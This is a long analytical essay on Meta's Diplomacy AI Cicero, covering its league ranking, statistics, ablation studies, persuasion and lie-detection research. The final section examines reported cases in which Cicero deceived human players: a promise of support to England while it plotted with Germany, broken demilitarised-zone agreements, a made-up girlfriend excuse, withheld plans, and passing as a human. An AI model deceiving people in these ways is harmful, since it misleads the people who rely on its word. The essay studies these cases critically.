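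Meta kept the secret partly because it expected people to treat a known machine differently, and later games suggest that they do. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes 24 games in which the researchers told people beforehand that they would face a program. People marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. Knowing that Cicero was a machine may not explain the whole gap, because people have more reason to lie to whoever is winning, and in these games that was usually a copy of Cicero.

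Secrecy also kept opponents from exploiting Cicero's habits, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *On the Diplomacy AI*. Eighteen people played at least five games with it, and two of them played 11. But they did not know they were facing the same player again, so they could not apply what they had learned about it in earlier games.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 later games, in which people knew about it. Each game had only two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places, 99 out of 168 overall. If the copies had been no stronger than the people, they would have won about 14 games. So Cicero did well even without secrecy, but the people were usually outnumbered and had few others to join forces with. Six people who knew that the seventh player was a program might do much better.

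Bakhtin and colleagues also report that Cicero passed as a person. No player's messages during the 40 games suggested that they suspected a program, and only one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards, in a post-game chat. Cicero's developers had chosen not to have a person join these chats on its behalf, because that would have felt like faking. The players had no particular reason to look for a machine, which weakens the evidence that Cicero could pass as a person.

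Players who had a reason to look for programs were better at spotting them. In the later games, players guessed which of their opponents were programs, and the researchers scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of programs a player found with the share of their accusations that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first move to 0.81 at the end. However, a person who accused all six opponents in a game with four copies of Cicero would score 0.8, so the final figure doesn't prove that people could tell Cicero from a human, although the steady rise suggests that they were learning something.

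### Cicero's place in the ranking

Bakhtin and colleagues published the average score and number of games of everyone who played with Cicero. Nine people had a higher average, which put Cicero tenth of 83. Six of those nine had played only once. Without the 37 people who played a single game, Cicero was fourth of 46, and this is the "top 10%" in Meta's announcement. Its place depends little on where one draws the line:

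| Minimum number of games | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's place | Position in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | Top 12% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | Top 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | Top 9% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | Top 11% |

Three people who played more than once finished above Cicero, with averages of 35.1% over 11 games, 30.4% over four and 27.5% over two. The 35.1% average is the most impressive human result in the league, because only one other person played as many games.

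The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* reported that about 10% of Cicero's human opponents beat it. That is roughly the share of people who had a higher average score than Cicero, but many more must have finished ahead of it in individual games. One league player, who described themselves as "generally crap" in the question session with MetaAI_Official, had done better than Cicero in two games out of three.

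The ranking is also slightly unfair to the human players. Each of them played against Cicero and five other people, while Cicero played against six people. If Cicero was stronger than the average league player, the human players had harder games than it did. Bakhtin and colleagues used Elo ratings to correct for this in the 2022 tournament without conversation, but the ranking here uses plain averages.

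As a rough correction, suppose an average league player had taken Cicero's place in every game and scored an equal share of the points, 14.3%, instead of Cicero's 25.8%. The other six players would have divided 85.7% of the points instead of 74.2%. If everyone gained in proportion, each person's average would rise by about 16%. A person who averaged 24.5% over six games would reach 28.3%, and one who averaged 22.7% over eight games would reach 26.3%. Both would pass Cicero, which would drop from second to fourth among the 19 regular players, and from fourth to seventh among the 46 who played more than once. That would still be a good result, but no longer in the top 10%.

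Meta AI's project page, *AI GAMEPLAY*, introduces the league under the heading "CICERO plays, and wins". Cicero won an eight-game tournament within the league, with 21 participants. Each participant could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. Someone who played six could therefore drop three bad results, a large advantage because Diplomacy scores vary so much. Only six participants played five or more games. The tournament games were also among the 40 league games, so the win adds little to the evidence from the league average.

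### "More than double" the human average

Meta's best-known figure is that Cicero scored more than twice as much as its human opponents, who averaged 12.4%. This sounds like a separate finding, but it follows directly from Cicero's own score. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%. If Cicero averages *s*, the six people must average (100 − *s*)/6, and Cicero's score divided by theirs is

6*s* / (100 − *s*).

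With *s* = 25.8, the people average 74.2/6, or 12.4%, so Cicero's average is 2.1 times theirs. Any player who averages more than 25% has more than double the average of their opponents. By the same calculation, the person who averaged 35.1% scored 3.2 times the average of the other players in those games, one of whom was always Cicero.

Cicero also scored 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3%, which sounds less impressive but describes the same result.

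### How much could be luck?

Forty games is a small sample for a game in which a good player can easily lose everything. Bakhtin and colleagues' simulations provide a way to estimate the uncertainty. In 280 games against six copies of a program that imitates people, Cicero averaged 32.0%, with an error of 1.7 percentage points. If this is a standard error, it equals the typical spread of single-game scores divided by the square root of the number of games. The spread is therefore

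1.7 × √280 ≈ 28 points.

For 40 games, the standard error is 28/√40, or about 4.5 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 17% to 35%.

Among other things, this estimate assumes that the 1.7 in the table of simulation results is a standard error, though the table does not label it as one. It probably is, because the same researchers did label their margins as standard errors in the tournament without conversation, where Diplodocus-High's margin of 4 points over 50 games also implies a spread of about 28 points.

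It also assumes that Cicero's scores vary as much against people as against programs, but they may vary less. In the same simulations, a weaker version of Cicero happened to average exactly 25.8%, with an error of 1.5 points. That implies a spread of 25 points and a range of about 18% to 34% for 40 games. The 37 people who played once had a spread of only 16 points, but they averaged 10.7%, and low scores vary less because nobody can score below zero.

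The calculation also treats the games as independent, although many of the same people played in several of them. If Cicero found one regular player especially easy to deal with, that advantage would recur across games, and the true uncertainty would be somewhat larger. Stopping a test after a lucky run could also inflate an average. Meta submitted its paper on 15 September, about halfway through the league, so the researchers had probably seen early results while games were still going on. But 40 is a round number, which looks more like a planned total than a decision to stop while results were good.

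Even at the lower end of the range, Cicero would score more than the equal share. An average player would have about one chance in 200 of doing as well as Cicero did, so Cicero was very likely better than the average player in this league.

Cicero's exact rank is far less certain. Going by the published scores, it would rank eighth among the 19 regular players if its true average were 17%, and level with the leader if it were 35%. The human players' averages are even less reliable than Cicero's, because most of the regulars played between five and eight games with it.

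The league had too few games to show whether the leading human was better than Cicero. With the same spread, an average over 11 games has a standard error of about 8.6 points. The leader was 9.2 points ahead of Cicero, and the standard error of that difference is about 9.7 points. The lead could easily be luck, especially since it is the best result of 18 regular human players, but Cicero could also be much weaker. To distinguish a player who averages 35% from one who averages 26% with reasonable confidence, each would need to play about 76 games.

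### How strong were the opponents?

No amount of luck or statistics matters much if the opponents were weak. The published averages make it possible to compare the people who came once with those who kept playing:

| Games played with Cicero | People | Places filled, out of 240 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 10.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 27 | 74 | 9.6% |
| 5 or more | 18 | 129 | 14.4% |

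Almost half of Cicero's opponents played only once, and 13 of those 37 scored nothing. But the one-time players filled only 15% of the human places, while the 18 regulars filled more than half. This weakens the reasonable suspicion that Cicero gained many of its points from beginners. The regulars also did noticeably better than everyone else, perhaps because they were stronger players to begin with or because people who did badly stopped coming.

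A calculation like the earlier one roughly estimates Cicero's score against regulars alone. If players divide the points in proportion to their league averages, Cicero would score 25.8/(25.8 + 6 × 14.4), or about 23%, against six typical regulars, which is still 1.6 times the equal share. The occasional players seem to have raised Cicero's score by only a few percentage points, so they do not explain its success.

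The published scores list people only by rank, so they can't be used to tell whether the regulars were experts. The developers said in the question session that the league had new players and experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. They did not say how many there were of each or name the tournaments.

The league player who had beaten Cicero twice saw a wide range of skill. They did not think anyone in their games was among the players the Diplomacy community considers the best, but later added that they had forgotten some "pretty good" people involved in testing and design. They also said that online Diplomacy is fragmented and that this was a new and very small variant. This is one person's impression, but it fits the developers' description of a mixed field.

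In their Communications of the ACM essay, Marcus and Davis call the results "genuinely impressive" but say that Cicero is not at or near the level of a world champion. They cite no games against champions as evidence, and the league results are not enough to confirm or refute the claim. A very good club player could score 26% in a mixed field, and so could a champion having an ordinary run. Without ratings or results from other events for the 18 regulars, nobody can tell from Cicero's place in the league how it would rank among tournament players.

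### Five-minute turns

Marcus and Davis also argue that blitz favours computers because it presumably involves less conversation, and that people may still do better in longer games. Cicero's opponents had little time to talk. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. If a game lasted all sixteen turns, that is about 18 messages per turn, or one every 16 seconds.

Cicero sent some nonsense. Experts rated about 10% of its messages as inconsistent with its plan or with the board, which led Gratch to think that it must be "saying a lot of crap". Those ratings cover the language model's messages before filters removed the worst ones, so the messages that people received were probably better. The filters still missed some errors, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero get away with them. They add that people make similar mistakes.

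The developers accept much of this criticism. They say people send about as many messages in games with 24-hour turns as in blitz, but the messages are longer and probably more complex. Opponents would also have time to question Cicero about a mistake, and its answers could contain further mistakes. It would also be harder to hide that Cicero is an AI, because a player who answers within five minutes at any time of day or night would soon seem strange.

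There is less agreement about what counts as a normal pace. In a forum discussion, *Facebook AI attains human-level in Diplomacy*, one participant says that live games normally allow 15 minutes per turn and that the five-minute turns in Cicero's games put people at an immense disadvantage. The same person is less worried about the early finish. Some major tournaments have also stopped in 1908, and experienced players know how to adjust to a fixed end.

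More time would also remove much of Cicero's advantage from holding six conversations at once, since a person with 15 minutes can talk properly with every neighbour.

The only direct evidence about slower play comes from the 24 later games, which had ten-minute turns, twice as long as before. Cicero won most of these games, but its copies also filled most of the places. Goff, who worked on Cicero, suggested in the question session that turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the hardest test, because players would write longer and more complex messages but still have to respond quickly to each other's plans.

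## Experiments that separate tactics from negotiation

Cicero's average score in the league could come from good moves, good negotiation, or both. To find out how much each contributed, researchers have switched off parts of Cicero, compared its orders before and after it talks, and measured how often its messages change people's plans.

### Silent and talkative versions of Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues ran simulated games in which one program played against six copies of another. The six were copies of either Cicero or an imitation program, which chooses both its orders and the plans behind its messages by predicting what a highly rated person would do. Each matchup had 280 games, 40 with each country, and the games stopped at the end of 1908, as in the league. The table shows the single program's average score.

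| Single program | Against six imitation programs | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% ± 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, more talkative | 50.4% ± 1.9% | 15.7% ± 1.2% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% ± 1.8% | 14.5% ± 1.1% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8% | not tested |
| Cicero, silent | 13.7% ± 1.2% | not tested |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring messages | 10.8% ± 1.1% | 10.5% ± 1.0% |
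| Cicero with a value function from human games only | 25.8% ± 1.5% | 8.2% ± 0.8% |
| Imitation program | 14.3% | 4.5% ± 0.5% |
| Imitation program, more talkative | 23.6% ± 1.6% | 4.8% ± 0.5% |
| Imitation program, silent | 1.1% ± 0.3% | not tested |

Cicero's score fell by more than half when it played silently against imitation programs. This may not show that conversation is crucial, because other results from these games make little sense as measures of negotiating skill. Cicero did at least as well without its intents and filters, although experts had rated messages written without intents as worse. An imitation program that sent messages scored 23.6%, far more than a silent Cicero's 13.7%, even though imitation programs do very badly against Ciceros.

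The scores make more sense as a measure of how many messages each program sent. The talkative setting cuts the wait before a message to 15 seconds, which leads Cicero to send about four times as many messages. Removing the filters also increases the number, because the program discards fewer messages. Bakhtin and colleagues plotted scores against message counts and found an almost perfect positive correlation, with no visible effect from the content of the messages.

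They blame the way the imitation programs learned from human games, in which two players who exchange many friendly messages are usually on good terms. A program that imitates these players becomes friendly towards anyone who writes to it often, whatever the messages say. An imitation model made a similar mistake when Russia thanked England for a convoy that England had never agreed to.

These games are therefore a poor test of what Cicero says. A program would score better in them by sending a stream of pleasantries, and sending nonsense would not lower its score. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves warn that imitation programs may be unreliable for judging changes to a program's dialogue.

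Cicero used the talkative setting in the league, so it matters whether sending more messages also works on people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from human games on webDiplomacy. It used a language model to label messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics more in a game year tended to gain more centres that year. The strongest correlation was 0.24, for discussing moves, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. Players who wrote more also tended to use every tactic more, so it is hard to separate the effect of skilful messages from the effect of writing more.

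Success may also cause some of the talking, since a growing power has more units to discuss and more neighbours who want its friendship. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners and losers when they held the same number of centres. The winners still used the tactics more often. But a player with a reliable ally would write more and win more, even if the extra messages had no effect.

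The games against six Ciceros are a better test of conversation because Cicero also accounts for what each player stands to gain. Against them, the talkative setting added only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. A Cicero that neither sent nor read messages averaged 10.5% instead of 14.3%, about a quarter less. Conversation therefore helped even among programs that extra messages could not fool.

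Replacing the value function with one trained only on human games lowered the average more, to 8.2%. The gap between 10.5% and 8.2% is less than two standard errors, so it is uncertain which loss is larger. Still, one improvement to how Cicero evaluates positions raised its score roughly as much as its entire ability to converse did.

### Support orders before and after talking

Bakhtin and colleagues also looked for the effects of conversation in the league games. For each turn, they worked out which orders Cicero would have given before anyone sent a message and compared them with its final orders. They did the same for Diplodocus-High, which ignores conversation.

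The comparison counts supports between players. A support for another player's move is "coordinated" if that player makes the move. Any support between players is "effective" if it changes the result. The table gives averages per game, and the last two columns include supports that the player received.

| Source of the orders | Supports given to other players | Effective supports | Coordinated support moves |
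|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's conversation | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Cicero, final orders | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Talking during the turn added about half a coordinated support move per game, an increase of 25%. The full benefit of conversation may be larger, because Cicero's early orders already reflected what players had said on previous turns. But the comparison also favours the final orders, since the other players chose their moves after talking to Cicero and so had adapted to its later plans.

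People made more supported moves than Cicero did, at 3.5 per game, yet their average score was less than half of Cicero's. Cicero probably also had more units than its typical opponent, and so more chances to give support. Its higher scores therefore did not come from being better at arranging supports. Stronger moves are a more likely explanation, although these counts leave out other benefits of talking, such as peace with a neighbor or a warning about a third player.

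### Replacing Cicero's messages with random ones

The most detailed independent study of Cicero is *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, by researchers at the University of Maryland and three other institutions. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries, with three copies able to send messages and the other four silent. In 60 games, the three sent messages normally. In another 60, the researchers let through only messages about game actions. In the last 60, they replaced each message with a random one from an old game, matched only for the year and the countries of the sender and recipient.

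Changing what the copies could say made little difference. Allowing only messages about game actions, the best setting, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers concluded that the choice of country mattered 14 times as much as the best form of communication.

That ratio means little, because the true value of the 0.2 could be zero or several times larger. The top of the range, 0.9 centres, would be a useful advantage, almost a fifth of an equal share of the board. The recipients were also all Ciceros, and Bakhtin and colleagues had found that extra messages have little effect on them, so the same messages might still persuade human players.

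### Turning conversation into orders

To measure persuasion and broken promises in games with people, the researchers needed to know which moves players proposed or promised in each message. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, a formal notation for who does what to whom in a sentence. It is more flexible than DAIDE's three-letter codes because it can record incomplete proposals and has terms for concepts such as betrayals and threats.

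Players often leave details out of their proposals. If England writes "I will support you there", the reader needs the map and the earlier messages to know which unit will support which move. Annotators therefore saw the season, the board, and who was writing to whom. They read 8,878 pieces of text from human games, each from one word to several sentences long. About half contained no information about moves. Only 598 stated everything needed, and 3,868 left out something, such as the location of a unit.

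The researchers then trained a program to do this translation automatically. They scored it by how closely its output matched the annotators', with 100 for a perfect match. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score from 22.8 to 61.9. Identifying the speaker and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names raised it to 66.6. At that level, the program can find many proposals but still makes many mistakes.

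### Who persuaded whom

For the 24 games in which people knew they were facing programs, the researchers recruited players through Diplomacy forums, including groups on Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. The study mentions top players among the participants but does not name them or give their ratings.

Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries. The gap was largest for Austria, 7.9 to 1.0, and smallest for Italy, 4.1 to 3.9. The researchers suggest that people keep up when playing countries that need careful coordination, such as Italy, and fall behind where coordination matters less. This is doubtful, because Austria is surrounded by rivals and often loses all its centres in human games, so its player depends heavily on the neighbours' goodwill. The samples were also small, with only about ten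 human results per country and just five for England.

The researchers compared players' final orders with their earlier plans, which people had written down and Cicero had stored as intents. They counted a player as persuaded if someone suggested a move that was not in the player's original plan and the player then made it. For example, if Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea and England talks Germany into sending it to Sweden instead, England has persuaded Germany. They counted a promise as broken if a player said they would make a move and then did not.

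| Sender and recipient | Messages | Successful attempts to persuade | Messages with a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. This is the best direct evidence that Cicero is a weaker negotiator than the people it beats.

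Cicero partly made up for its low success rate by writing more. About 8% of its 6,960 messages to people, or roughly 560, tried to change their plans, and roughly 60 of these succeeded. People made about 180 attempts to change each other's plans, and roughly 40 succeeded. Cicero therefore changed people's plans more often in total, although there were also more copies of Cicero than people.

Cicero's identity may also explain some of the difference. People may have rejected good suggestions because they came from a machine, or from the player who was winning. In the league, where nobody knew about Cicero, the same messages might have worked better.

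The measure has other weaknesses. It goes back only one message, so it misses plans that players work out over a long exchange. It can also credit a suggestion when the recipient changed their mind for another reason. When the researchers checked its results by hand, 81% of the cases it identified were real, and it found 72% of all real cases. A suggestion can also succeed without helping the player who made it.

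In practice, persuasion and tactics overlap. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a test game in which Cicero, playing France, and one of the researchers, playing Turkey, were competing for Tunis. Cicero told Turkey it could take Serbia and Rome instead, and Turkey replied that those were impossible targets. Cicero then described a route for the Turkish fleet through the Ionian and Tyrrhenian Seas that would capture Rome in the fall. Turkey agreed that these were good ideas. The researchers chose this example because it went well, but it shows how a program can persuade someone by finding a better move for them.

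### Lies and suspicion

People in the 24 games labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. They labelled 14.4% of Cicero's messages as false, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, even though Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did.

People were also poor at recognising lies. By their own account, they told each other 45 lies, and the recipients spotted five. Picking 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three. Cicero's bad reputation is therefore weak evidence of how it behaved, but the reputation could still have made its offers less persuasive.

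The figures for broken promises are less reliable than those for persuasion. In a check of 4,792 messages, the method flagged 39 as broken promises, and experts confirmed 20 of them. It missed another eight. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, but the translation turned this into a promise to move to Serbia. False alarms occurred in about 0.4% of honest messages. If they were equally common for people and for Cicero, they would make the measured difference smaller than the real one, so Cicero probably did break fewer promises.

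A broken promise is also different from a lie. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and labelled the message true, but then moved there. France may have been sincere at first and changed its mind. The method also misses lies that don't mention a move. When Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance, Italy accepted without meaning it, and there was no order to compare with that promise.

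Experts and players disagreed about what counted as a lie. In a sample of 1,611 messages, players had labelled 75 of their own as lies, and experts agreed about only three. The experts identified 13 other messages as lies that the senders had labelled as true or neutral. These numbers allow a rough comparison of how often Cicero and people lie, but not a precise rate for either. There is a separate dispute about whether Cicero's broken promises amount to dishonesty.

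After the games, the researchers collected 42 survey responses. About 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the AI players. About half disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs, and about half disagreed that they enjoyed talking to them. These answers fit the low rate of persuasion, though people who are losing to a program may judge it harshly.

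### Detecting an offer that is too good to be true

Several of the same researchers later used Cicero's value function to look for lies. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a deceptive offer should look attractive ("bait"), hurt the victim if it turns out to be false ("switch"), and benefit the liar ("edge").

Suppose England offers to support France's attack on Burgundy but may be planning to enter Picardy instead. France's original plan was to stay at home and defend. If *u_F* is France's expected score, *u_E* is England's, and France's action comes first in each pair, then

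Bait = u_F(attack, support) − u_F(defend, support)

Switch = u_F(attack, support) − u_F(attack, Picardy)

Edge = u_E(attack, Picardy) − u_E(defend, Picardy)

If France expects 24% of the points from attacking with England's support, and 20% from defending while England gives that support anyway, the bait is 4 points. If France attacks and England enters Picardy instead, France might expect only 13%, so the switch is 11 points. England might expect 21% from entering Picardy if France attacks, but 16% if France defends, so the edge is 5 points. All three are positive, so France has good reason to be suspicious.

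The researchers trained a small neural network to combine these three numbers with the wording of the message. They tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had labelled as lies. The network caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm. For comparison, the researchers asked Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge the messages. Llama caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

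The only false alarm was an honest offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. The method detects good opportunities to lie, but a person's character or past behaviour may show that they will not take them.

On a larger set of games that Meta provided, the method flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 73% of these as deceptive. The reviewers could check only promises about specific orders. The study does not show how much of the method's accuracy came from Cicero's value function, because it did not test the same network on the wording of the messages alone.

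Still, the results suggest that Cicero's estimates can help recognise a dangerous offer. Part of what looks like social skill in Diplomacy may come from evaluating positions well. But the method missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of those contained no specific proposal it could evaluate. These 41 included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information, which take more than tactical skill to understand.

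### Giving people Cicero's moves or its messages

Another way to separate the two skills is to give human players advice on each one separately. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes PHOLUS, an adviser built from Cicero. It showed players the moves Cicero would make in their position, the messages it would send, or both.

The experiment had 12 games with 41 players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The novices came from university board game clubs and did not know the rules beforehand. The experienced players came from Diplomacy websites and face-to-face tournaments. On every turn, each player was randomly assigned to one of four groups: no advice, message advice, move advice or both. Random assignment matters because, if players had chosen whether to get advice, those who wanted it might have been the weaker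 ones.

Gu and colleagues then estimated how advice affected the number of centres a player gained or lost each turn, allowing for country, experience and stage of the game. Players did best with both kinds of advice, and move advice alone also helped slightly. They did slightly worse with no advice, by about 0.05 centres per turn, and slightly worse with message advice alone. These effects are small, since 0.05 centres per turn would add up to less than one centre over sixteen moves.

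Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but 6.3% of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages. These rates leave out advice that players only partly followed. For instance, one player turned a short suggested question about Galicia into a full sentence with the same meaning.

The results suggest that Cicero's moves are more useful to people than its messages, but the experiment put the messages at a disadvantage. Good conversation often helps a player several turns later, when an ally keeps a promise or decides not to attack. By then the player might have been in another group, and the estimate would not have counted the benefit as an effect of the earlier message. Cicero also writes its messages to fit a particular plan, so they may have helped less when a player had no move advice and might not have been following that plan.

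The Cicero messages that PHOLUS suggested to players could answer the latest message but overlook the country whose help mattered. In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested replies that shifted the blame. The player ignored them and asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, for support. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the centre. Players also complained that PHOLUS's advice was sometimes hostile towards countries they wanted as allies.

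In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Gu and colleagues say that novices are often eliminated early, but they had no comparison group of novices who played whole games without advice. The result is encouraging evidence for Cicero's advice as a whole, and most of the benefit probably came from the suggested moves, since the novices accepted far more of those than messages.

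### Playing people with fewer words

The evidence so far suggests that Cicero wins mainly through its moves, but none of these studies measured how many games it would lose to people if it could not talk freely. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* outlines a plan in an appendix for a test that would come close. Cicero would play five to ten more games against people and could communicate only about moves, with no small talk or general appeals to friendship.

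If Cicero won about as often as before, its freer conversation would have contributed little. But ten games would reveal only a very large change, and with several copies of Cicero in each game, one could win even if its messages convinced nobody. A better test would put one Cicero among six people and randomly assign it to talk freely, only propose moves, or send no messages.

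## Whether Cicero was honest, and whether experts must lie

In the 24 later games, Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did, yet players suspected it of lying more often than they suspected each other. Critics have accused it of lying in the 2022 league, but its developers say it never lied on purpose. The dispute matters in judging Cicero's level of play because players disagree about whether anyone can be an expert at Diplomacy without deceiving people.

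### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy. They meant that its language model writes each message to match the orders Cicero is planning at that moment. But Cicero reconsiders its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. The claim therefore covers what Cicero plans when it writes, not whether it will keep that plan until the end of the turn.

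Other descriptions made stronger claims. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes a tweet by Mike Lewis, one of the developers, who called Cicero "designed to never intentionally backstab" but added that "sometimes it changes its mind". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* states that Cicero does not lie.

It helps to separate several things that people call lying. Suppose France expects England to support its attack on Burgundy, but the English army in Belgium goes to Picardy instead. England could have misled France in four ways:

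- England had already decided on Picardy when it promised support. This is a lie.
- England meant to give the support when it promised, but found a better move before the turn ended. This is a sincere promise that England later dropped.
- England promised nothing. It chatted about Germany, let France assume the best and kept quiet about Picardy. This is withholding a plan.
- England meant to write that it would not help, but left out the word "not". This is a language error, though France is just as badly off.

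Meta tried to prevent lies and language errors, but its design leaves Cicero free to drop promises and withhold plans. Some errors also got through. In the developers' test, the filter for messages that contradict Cicero's plan missed 7 of them and let through about 760 other messages, so about 0.9% of what passed was contradictory. At that rate, nearly 50 of the more than 5,000 messages Cicero sent in the league would have contradicted its plan at the time, or slightly more than one per game. This estimate is rough because it rests on only seven messages.

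### The transcripts in *AI Deception*

The best-known case against Meta comes from *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems that later appeared in the journal *Patterns* (2024). Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They also accused Meta of persuading *Science* to publish a "falsehood".

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. To pass their test for promises, a player must make a promise sincerely and then keep it.

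They also say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of human games, which is only partly right. Meta removed likely lies from the training data for the model that labeled old messages with intents, but the language model itself still learned from messages that contained lies. If a player had falsely promised support, the label would ideally still show that support, so the language model would learn to promise support when the plan was to give it.

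The most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France against people playing England and Germany. Cicero planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to support England there if anybody attacked. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and remarked that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack when it made the promise.

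If a person had sent these messages, almost everybody would call the promise a lie. With Cicero, there are two other possibilities. Its plan may have switched to helping England during their conversation and then switched back. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible, but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. The promise may also have been one of the language errors that the filter missed. Cicero's stored intent at the moment of the promise could show which explanation is right, but Park and colleagues argue from the transcript, where the order of the messages isn't enough to tell.

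Even on the kindest reading, Cicero meant its promise for a few minutes at most. It then let England keep believing something it had just told Germany was false. It at least dropped a promise and withheld its new plan, and it may have lied.

Cicero won this game with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say that its repeated deception helped, which is plausible, but a single game cannot show how Cicero would have done if it had kept its word.

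In the second example, from the same game, Cicero and England agreed on a demilitarised zone, which both promised to keep their units out of. Cicero soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Here the agreement came before the proposal, so this looks like a sincere promise that Cicero later dropped. Park and colleagues count it as a betrayal because Cicero failed the second part of their test.

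That part of the test is too strict. *We need to talk about Cicero* gives the example of someone who agrees in good faith to share a flat and then gets a dream job in another town. Leaving may inconvenience the other person, but it doesn't make the original agreement dishonest. The essay adds that a decent person would warn the flatmate promptly, which Cicero never did with its allies. But a Diplomacy player who warns an ally of an attack gives that ally time to defend, so almost every stab would fail this standard.

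A deeper problem is that a demilitarised zone normally lasts several turns, but Cicero plans only the current one. When it promises to stay out of an area for years, it has no real plan to do so, even if it has no plan to attack.

In the third example, Cicero played Austria and attacked a human Russia after agreeing not to. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria. The attack again looks like a dropped promise, though the quoted messages do not show when the plan changed. The explanation is harder to classify, because Cicero predicts its neighbours' moves and may have expected an attack. But its intents contain only orders, so the language model had no access to the calculation behind the attack and wrote the sort of reason a person might give.

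In the last example, Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes during a game, and a player asked where it had been. Cicero, playing France, replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its developers, shared the exchange on Twitter as a joke. The statement was false when Cicero made it, and Park and colleagues suggest that it may have won the player's trust. But Cicero didn't plan to invent a girlfriend. Its language model imitated how people explain an absence, and the filters failed to block the message. This is closer to a language error than a lie. Meta decided on the larger deception, which was that a person was playing France.

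### What the developers replied

Cicero's developers had answered similar accusations in December 2022, before the survey appeared. MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero sometimes fails to follow through because it changes its mind, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, the former world champion who worked on the program, added that it "lied" only by accident. Goff, who could see Cicero's plans during games, said that it meant its messages when it sent them.

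Plans are better evidence of sincerity than transcripts, so Goff's account deserves some weight. But it is a general recollection from a member of the team, and it does not address the North Sea exchange.

The developers also look at whether a message matched the plan behind it, while Park and colleagues look at what other players came to believe. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes the second approach and classes Cicero as deceptive, while accepting that Meta engineered it to be honest. This approach makes sense for judging harm, because England would have lost the North Sea whether or not Cicero had planned to deceive it. It is less useful for judging skill, because planning a deception is different from dropping a promise when a better move turns up.

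Neither approach shows how often Cicero misled people. Park and colleagues present a few striking examples but no rate, and critics could find such examples in any large collection of Diplomacy messages. The counts of broken promises in the later games suggest that Cicero was more reliable than the people it played, and USC ISI's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* describes it as less deceptive than humans. "Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of Cicero's messages about its moves compared with human players' messages, but "never lies" is too strong.

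### Misleading people without a false statement

Cicero can also mislead people by leaving things out. One filter drops messages that contradict its plan, and another drops messages that would lower its expected score, so together they can remove both a lie about a planned attack and a warning of it.

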